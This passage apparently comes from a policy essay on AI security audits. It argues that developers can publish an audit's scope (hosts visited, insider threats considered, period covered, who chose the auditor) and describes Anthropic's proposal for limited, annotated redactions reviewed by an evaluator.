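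Secrecy also can't justify hiding an audit's scope. A developer could publish which hosts the auditor visited, whether the audit considered attacks by the hosts' executives and contractors, which period the tests covered and who chose the auditor. None of that would help a thief much. Under Anthropic's proposal, developers could redact public documents only as far as necessary and would have to note the nature of each redaction, and the evaluator would comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. A public list of what the auditor did not examine would be a useful equivalent for hosts.
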